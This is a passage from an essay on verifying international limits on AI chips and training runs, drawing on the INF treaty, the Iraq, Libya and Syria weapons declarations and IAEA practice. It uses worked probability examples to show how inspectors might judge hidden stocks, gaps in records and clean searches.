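The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987 worked this way, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was the first American treaty to allow each side's inspectors onto the other's soil. The main Soviet weapon it covered was the SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile first deployed in the late 1970s.

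American officials did not know how many SS-20s existed. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in November, a few weeks before the treaty was signed, that the United States estimated the Soviet Union had 441 deployed SS-20s and about 110 older SS-4s, or 551 in all. The Soviet Union declared 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles, 15 per cent fewer than the American estimate. It also declared 356 that were not deployed, according to the treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

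The totals differed in the other direction. American intelligence had expected the treaty to cover at least 2,000 Soviet warheads, including those on shorter-range missiles and spares, but the Soviet count was more than 2,900. Some officials guessed that the Soviet figure included retired SS-4s that nobody had destroyed and more spare missiles than expected. The Americans had probably counted deployed missiles more reliably than stored ones, because satellites can see launchers and bases. Chip inspectors would have the same difficulty counting spares in a warehouse.

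The uncertainty became a political issue in Washington. The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file of briefing papers for a Senate hearing on the treaty, includes a 1985 letter from Senator Jesse Helms accusing the agency of habitually underestimating Soviet forces. The CIA withheld at least ten pages when it released the file in 2012. An agreement that allowed some SS-20s would have made the dispute harder to resolve, because the United States would have had to show that the Soviet total was above the limit. Under a complete ban, the permitted number after the elimination period was zero, whatever the starting number had been.

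The two sides still exchanged figures and checked them. American inspectors had 60 days in July and August 1988 to visit 133 Soviet facilities, according to the National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s*. They then watched the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles of all banned types by May 1991, while Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of 846 American ones, as FAS reports. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts 654 SS-20s destroyed. The data agreement listed 650 second stages, presumably one for each SS-20, since the SS-4 had only one stage. The Soviet Union could have completed the other four missiles after the two sides compiled their data.

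None of this proved that the Soviet Union had declared every SS-20, since the baseline visits checked only what was on the Soviet list. But the treaty made a hidden missile less useful, because it banned production and flight tests. The Soviet army could not have fired an SS-20 to check that it still worked after years in storage, or had crews practise launching one in the open. American monitors outside the Votkinsk factory might have seen replacements leaving.

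Even so, the test ban may have had a gap. Time reported that nobody on the American negotiating team had seen an SS-20, and that the Soviet side at first provided only a poor photocopy of a photograph. The magazine said one possible reason was that the SS-20 was identical to the first two stages of the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. If so, the Soviet Union could have learned something about its SS-20s by testing SS-25s, and might have been able to use parts made for one missile in the other.

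A ban also works only if the parties agree on what it covers. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia repeatedly denied this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty's compliance commission met in 2016 but made no progress, although American officials said they had evidence of a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The parties to a chip agreement could have the same argument over a processor just below the performance threshold, unless they listed the covered models by name and updated the list as new ones appeared.

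The single-find rule would make it riskier to spread hidden chips over many places. Suppose a state hid 60,000 chips in twelve sites of 5,000, and each site had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others. The chance that someone would find at least one is:

1 − 0.9^12 = 72 per cent

Under a complete ban, finding 5,000 unregistered chips would prove a violation and justify a wider search. If unregistered chips were legal up to some total, the same discovery would prove only that those 5,000 existed. The state would face the same risk of discovery with all 60,000 chips at a single site only if that site were much easier to find than each small one.

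Hidden chips would lose less of their value than hidden missiles. The owner can test the chips indoors at any time by running a program, so a chip agreement has no equivalent of the ban on missile flight tests. The owner could not openly return a broken chip to the manufacturer or sell surplus chips to a law-abiding buyer, but neither restriction would stop a training run of a few months.

Honest mistakes would also be far more common. If owners forgot to register only 0.1 per cent of 500,000 chips, inspectors would eventually find some of those 500 in cupboards and disused servers. These finds would show that the rule had been broken, but not whether the government had planned it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids much of this problem by allowing up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, but the exemption also means that finding a few chips may not prove a violation.

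A complete ban on unregistered chips would work best after a correction period that gives owners time to register what they have, and with a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary computers. Inspectors can show a violation by finding an unregistered chip, but however long they go without finding one, some may remain.

### Letting the hidden stock lose weight

A hidden stock stays roughly the same size while the rest of the world keeps buying chips, so it could eventually become too small to matter. Suppose hidden chips provide 5 per cent of all computing capacity at the start, declared chips provide the other 95 per cent, and the declared capacity doubles every year. After three years the hidden share is:

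5 ÷ (5 + 95 × 2^3) = 5 ÷ 765 = 0.65 per cent

Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of quarterly chip sales has doubled every nine months. If the declared stock grew at that pace, it would be 16 times as large after three years. The last column of the table shows the case where the parties instead stop production, 5 per cent of the declared chips fail each year, and the hidden chips sit unused and do not fail.

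| Years after the start | Hidden share if declared stock doubles yearly | If it doubles every nine months | If production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 0.33% | 5.8% |

Under a production freeze, the hidden share rises slightly because the declared chips wear out first. It would rise faster if the parties agreed to reductions. Scrapping half of the declared stock on the first day, for example, would raise the hidden share from 5 to 9.5 per cent. An agreement meant to slow AI development might well include a freeze or cuts, and the parties could not then count on dilution.

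Growth helps only if new chips are reliably registered. Suppose 2 per cent of new capacity escaped registration while the declared stock doubled every year. A hidden stock of 5 units at the start would grow to about 19 units after three years, and its share would fall only to 2.4 per cent. If the same proportion escaped every year, the share could approach 2 per cent but never fall below it, unless hidden chips failed faster than declared ones.

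Wear would reduce the hidden stock, though nobody knows how quickly. If a constant share of the remaining chips failed each year, and chips lasted three to six years on average, which Epoch AI gives as their typical lifespan, between 37 and 61 per cent would remain after three years. An owner who could not buy replacements openly would keep old chips running longer and could repair broken servers with parts from others.

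A limit on training runs is a fixed number of operations, so it does not become harder to break just because unmonitored chips are a smaller share of the total. In reply to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion.

At the end of 2025, 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity was about a million H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of that size could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 29 days. Three years later, the same run would still take 29 days if every chip survived, or 79 days if 37 per cent did. Better algorithms would by then let the owner train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

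Dilution is more useful when an agreement is about the balance between the parties. For example, if the United States and China agreed to keep their computing capacity at a fixed ratio, a hidden stock worth 0.65 per cent of the total would hardly affect that ratio. The hidden stock would remain unverified, but new production would make it a smaller share of the total. The parties could therefore tolerate a poor starting figure for a few years, provided they let production continue and kept it under close control.

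### Checking what declared chips do

Most of the published agreements limit what chips may do, so inspectors would have to check how owners use their chips as well as where the chips are. A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which argues for a ban on superintelligent AI, lists ways to do this at declared sites. They include inspectors and cameras, measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic, security features on the chips, and repeating some of the owner's calculations elsewhere.

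Electricity is the simplest of these to measure. A meter shows roughly how many chips are busy, so inspectors can tell whether a supposedly idle hall is in use. It is less useful for identifying the work. A long training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, while a service that answers users' questions usually has quiet hours. But an owner could hide the difference by filling those hours with other work.

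Network traffic gives a better indication. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to it, whereas a small group of chips can answer a question without exchanging data with the others. The draft would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips to separate training from ordinary use. Sending a 200-gigabyte model update, for example, would take 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second and nearly 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit a second. Slow links would make ordinary training methods impractical, though developers are working on methods that exchange updates less often.

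Re-run checks would require the owner to keep a log of every job, with its inputs, results and the chips it used. Inspectors would pick parts of the log at random and repeat them on their own machines. If the owner had invented a job to cover a secret training run, the results would probably not match. Inspectors should also compare the time taken, since an owner could log a real job as taking 100 hours when it took 60. They would have to accept tiny differences in the results, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

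The amount of re-running looks manageable. A run of 10^24 operations would take up about 0.19 per cent of the 360 million chip-hours that the 500,000 declared chips supply in a month. If each sample covered one hour of work by 64 chips, inspectors would need to re-run about 1,560 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including part of that run. This would take about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 0.03 per cent of the month's total. The calculation assumes that the log covers all the work and that inspectors recognise a false entry when they re-run it.

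Incomplete logs would be a problem under a strict limit. If 1 per cent of the month's chip-hours were unexplained, the owner could have used those 3.6 million hours for five runs of 10^24. The same gap would be harmless under a limit of 10^27, since the owner would need 16 years of unexplained hours at that rate to reach it.

Re-running a job could expose the model, the data or the users' questions, which would worry owners. The draft's commentary calls for methods that are secure and limited to what inspectors need. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a site, the draft would require the owner to switch off the chips there, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. That rule gives the owner a reason to cooperate, though a military might prefer to leave the agreement.

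All of these checks work only at sites that inspectors know about. A meter in a declared hall does not measure the electricity used in another building, and inspectors cannot re-run a job from a log they have never seen, so none of these checks would detect the 60,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example.

Checks on how declared chips are used could still make the hidden chips less useful. A state that secretly trained a new model would probably want to use it widely, which might take far more chips than it had hidden. If inspectors allowed only approved models on declared chips, they could detect the new one by re-running computations, so the state would have to run it on the hidden chips alone. This limit would hamper a company that wanted millions of customers more than a government that wanted a few hundred copies for weapons research or hacking.

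## Deciding what a gap or a clean result means

Inspectors eventually have to tell governments what they believe about the starting stock. Someone can mistake a gap in the records for a hidden stock, as happened in Iraq, or accept a declaration that leaves out a real one, as happened in Libya and Syria. In all three countries, outsiders got close to the truth only after the government that wrote the declaration had fallen. The parties to a chip agreement could not realistically wait for that.

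### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few records. It admitted some of this in 1992 but did not admit to a biological weapons programme until 1995. By then the inspectors had good reason to disbelieve Iraq, and Iraq had destroyed the best evidence for the parts of its story that were true.

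The inspectors drew up a balance for each type of weapon, and many did not add up. Hans Blix, who had dealt with North Korea as head of the IAEA and now led the UN's inspectors in Iraq, gave the Security Council an example in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix warned the council not to jump to the conclusion that this agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

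The American government had already reached a firmer conclusion. On 5 February the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the council that Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, which he called a conservative estimate. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It reported in September 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. American troops later found several thousand more shells and bombs left over from before 1991.

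Physical remains can close part of such a gap. In early 2003 Iraq dug up a site where it said it had destroyed bombs filled with biological agents, and inspectors could account for most of the 157 it had declared. But they could not tell from the casings how much anthrax Iraq had made. Chips would be easier, because inspectors could account for a broken chip if its identity was still readable. A government that plans to scrap old chips before joining an agreement should therefore keep the remains.

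### Libya and Syria: the declared stock was destroyed

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 empty bombs, and within weeks it crushed the bombs under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported further weapons. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed that these included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Gaddafi's government had kept off its declaration for more than seven years.

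Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). Inspectors accounted for everything Syria had declared, but the declaration itself was wrong. Bashar al-Assad's government had amended it 17 times by January 2022 (Global Issues, *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons*, 2022) and 20 times by the time the government fell in December 2024 (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Inspectors had raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014 and settled only seven.

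The new government let the inspectors in. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Syria submitted three more amendments in June, bringing the total to at least 23. The new amendments added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to *Assad’s chemical legacy*, from the Polish defence site Defence24. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

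Defence24 concludes that the discovery of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria in May proved the country's declaration incomplete and left the true size of the programme unknown. That reading is better supported than the one in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report, which describes the discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. By late May inspectors had visited more than 20 of the suspected locations and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. At the same rate, the remaining 80 or so would include another 16. That is probably too high, because inspectors tend to visit the most promising places first, but it suggests that they have more to find. In early November they identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to a statement by the OPCW's head that Asharq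 Al-Awsat reported on 24 November.

Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW. In October, Syria's foreign minister said that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors may therefore also face a problem like Iraq's, in which an honest government cannot account for what its predecessor made.

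### What a gap is worth as evidence

An unexplained gap shows that evidence is missing, not that weapons or chips are hidden. A declaration can also be incomplete even when the account balances.

How suspicious a gap should make inspectors depends on how often honest states have one. Suppose they put the chance of a large hidden stock at 20 per cent. They believe that 80 per cent of states with a hidden stock would have an unexplained gap in their old sales records, but so would 60 per cent of honest states, because resellers lose ledgers. Of 1,000 such states, 160 would be hiding chips and have a gap (80 per cent of 200), and 480 would be honest and have a gap (60 per cent of 800). The chance that a state with a gap is hiding chips is:

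160 ÷ (160 + 480) = 25 per cent

The gap has raised the estimate by only five points. A discovery that is rare in honest states would raise it much more. For example, if inspectors would find thousands of undeclared chips running in a guarded building in half of the dishonest states but only 2 per cent of the honest ones, finding them would raise the estimate from 20 to 86 per cent.

### How far a clean search should lower suspicion

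The same method works when inspectors search and find nothing. Suppose they again start at 20 per cent, and their search has a 70 per cent chance of finding a large hidden stock if there is one. Of 1,000 states, 200 have a hidden stock and the search misses 60 of them. The other 800 have nothing to find. The chance that a state that passes the search has a hidden stock is:

60 ÷ (60 + 800) = 7 per cent

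The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody can measure. After a clean search, inspectors who began at 50 per cent would end at 23 per cent, while those who began at 5 per cent would end below 2 per cent. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level a verifier might accept. A clean search would meet that standard for inspectors who began at 20 per cent but not for those who began at 50. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to lift a sanction after the same clean search. If each stated its starting figure before the search, they would at least know what they disagreed about.

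The size of stock the search could find also matters. A search with a 70 per cent chance of finding 80,000 chips might have only a 5 per cent chance of finding 800. Failing to find the smaller stock would lower a 20 per cent suspicion only to 19 per cent.

Further searches help much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose a quarter of hidden stocks are in places none of the methods can reach, such as a deep tunnel with its own power supply and a small, loyal staff. Each method finds 93 per cent of the rest, so it still finds 70 per cent of all hidden stocks. The table gives the chance that a hidden stock remains after each clean search, starting from 20 per cent before the first.

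| Clean searches | If the methods fail independently | If a quarter of stocks are out of reach of all methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.9% |

With the blind spot, the figure never falls below 5.9 per cent, however many times inspectors search. A different kind of search, such as offering rewards to informants inside the tunnel, would help more than a fourth satellite survey.

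Reports that suggest guilt can share a source too. Powell also told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, a claim that relied mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Analysts who saw his story in several agencies' reports could easily have counted it more than once.

### The easiest way to cheat

A cheat can choose which kind of cheating to try, so a high detection rate for one kind does not make up for a low rate for another. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal. They divide verification into four subgoals: checking that declared computing happened as reported, that it was allowed, that declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips.

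Suppose the chance of detection is 95 per cent for false reports of declared computing, 90 per cent for declared work that breaks the rules, 90 per cent for unreported work on declared chips, and 40 per cent for hidden chips. A rational cheat would use hidden chips, so the overall chance of detection would be 40 per cent. It would stay at 40 even if the parties spent another billion dollars on raising detection of false reports from 95 to 99 per cent. Spending on finding hidden chips would raise the overall chance, up to 90 per cent. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule only caps how many chips each party may own, inspectors can skip the checks on how chips are used. Such a rule would be simpler, but it would depend entirely on finding hidden chips.

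Baker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of this argument. Some ways of cheating are more expensive than others, so a cheat may choose a cheaper one despite a higher risk of discovery. A state that entered an agreement with no hidden chips, for example, would have to acquire them under surveillance. A cheat could also combine several small violations, for example by doing half of a forbidden training run on hidden chips and half in unexplained hours at declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a safety margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

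### After an anomaly

Most anomalies will be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly intrusive and expensive responses. Suppose manufacturers' records show that buyers in the state with 500,000 declared chips received another 45,000 before the starting date. These chips appear in neither the declaration nor any record of destruction.

Inspectors would begin by asking the state for an explanation, which takes little effort and keeps a clerical error from becoming a diplomatic crisis. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that favours a permanent commission of experts for such questions, so that asking them is routine. But a request also alerts a state that is cheating and gives it time to prepare a story, and the state may not answer, so each request needs a deadline. In November 2022 the OPCW was still trying to arrange a 25th round of talks with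 Syria, which had owed it declarations and documents since 2019, according to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022).

Suppose the state replies that its companies exported 30,000 of the chips and scrapped 15,000. Inspectors would ask for the export papers and scrap records and compare them with the receiving countries' records. A false story is hard to keep consistent across documents that other people hold, and the state does not have to open any secret site. But an honest owner may have no papers. Inspectors can also receive too many, and Syria, for example, has handed over more than 100,000 pages. If importers confirmed 28,000 of the exports and nobody could document the scrapping, 17,000 chips would remain unexplained.

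Inspectors could then check a larger sample at declared sites, especially those of the companies that bought the missing chips. They already have the right to enter, and the disruption gives owners a reason to keep better records. This step might reveal chips that owners had used as replacements or forgotten to list, but a careful cheat would keep undeclared chips away from declared sites.

Special access, for example to the last recorded buyer's warehouse, is the only one of these steps that can directly reveal a stock in an undeclared building. States also have the most reason to resist it, as North Korea did, and accusers have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections of chemical sites. If a state objects that access would expose secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, starting with the state's own employees and bringing in foreign inspectors only if doubts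 remain. The employees would need protection, since their government could punish them for answering honestly.

In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips at once. It would also be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, switching off all 500,000 for a week would cost:

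500,000 × 168 hours × $2 = $168 million

A rival might also support a shutdown mainly to slow a competitor. And if the suspicion is that 17,000 chips are hidden, switching off the declared ones leaves the hidden ones running. A shutdown is therefore a reasonable response to signs of forbidden training in a declared data hall, but a poor one to a gap in the starting inventory.

The last step is to refer the case to the governments that can impose penalties. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the questions about its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. The penalty made the violation official but did not produce the missing weapons, which inspectors found only after the government had changed. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog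 reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) explains that the council restored the rights in July 2026 to reward Syria's cooperation, although the declaration was still incomplete. That was sensible, because a government has less reason to help if it gets no relief until every old question is settled. Restored rights therefore don't show that a declaration is complete.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a state cannot build up to a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. But these penalties could also fall on honest states with poor records. A fair rule would penalise states for refusing access or destroying records after the starting date, which they can avoid, but not for old gaps they may be unable to repair.

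### Conclusions that inspectors can defend

Suppose visits to the buyers' warehouses turn up 12,000 of the 17,000 chips, leaving 5,000 unexplained. Inspectors could still make three useful statements about the state if they gave the evidence for each.

| Statement | What inspectors should publish with it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| We found no diversion of declared chips | Sample size, date, and the smallest loss they would probably have noticed | The state diverted fewer chips than that |
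| The declared starting stock agrees with independent records within a stated range | The sources, the range, and who supplied the figures | The state omitted a stock that fits within the range |
| We found no sign of undeclared stock | Where they looked, how, and the smallest site they could have found | The state has smaller sites, or sites out of reach of every method |

None of these means that the declaration was complete. The IAEA makes a similar distinction. In states that have only the basic safeguards agreement, it normally concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Where the Additional Protocol is also in force, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It has drawn this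 conclusion for more than 70 states and reconsiders it every year.

The word "all" goes beyond what inspectors can prove, because they can only infer from an absence of signs that nothing is there. The IAEA can justify that inference when it has had wide access for years and a state's imports, research and waste all fit its declared programme, but the agency does not make the inference automatically. While Iran was applying the protocol provisionally, from 2016 to early 2021, the IAEA kept reporting that it had verified the non-diversion of declared material and was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared material. A chip inspectorate could adopt the same two levels of conclusion, but it should not use the higher one until it has tested its searches on sites hidden for that purpose.

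Inspectors should also be free to reopen a question. In December 2015 the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research, on the timetable of the nuclear deal. Schiff recounts how an archive that Israeli intelligence obtained in 2018 described undeclared work on explosives and detonators, and led inspectors to a warehouse with uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. An agreement can set a deadline for inspectors to report, but it should not require them to declare the matter settled.

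International Standard on Auditing 510 covers almost the same situation in financial auditing. It applies to an auditor's first year with a client, including cases where nobody audited the year before. The auditor must look for errors in the opening balances that would matter to this year's accounts. If nobody independent watched the opening stock count, the auditor can count the stock now and work backwards through purchases and sales. If that does not provide enough evidence, the auditor must either approve the accounts except for the possible effects of the opening stock (a qualified opinion), or decline to give an opinion if those effects could undermine the accounts as a whole.

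Where the law permits, the standard also allows an auditor who counted only the closing stock to approve the year-end balance sheet but qualify the opinion on the year's profit, which depends on the opening stock. Chip inspectors could likewise report without reservation on the chips they counted and qualify what they say about the past.

Inspectors would decide whether to qualify a statement or withhold it based on the training limit. The 5,000 unexplained chips would need many years to break a limit of 10^27 operations, so inspectors could give a qualified statement. The same chips could break a limit of 10^24 within a week, so under that limit inspectors should decline to say whether the state is complying.

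Under the higher limit, their statement might read: "We checked 1,500 of the 500,000 chips on the original declaration and found them all. If 1,000 had been missing, we would have had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. We looked for undeclared data centres above 10 MW and found none, but our methods could not reliably find smaller ones. We also found 12,000 chips in storage, which the state has added to its declaration. We cannot account for another 5,000 that its companies bought before the starting date, and we do not know whether they still exist."
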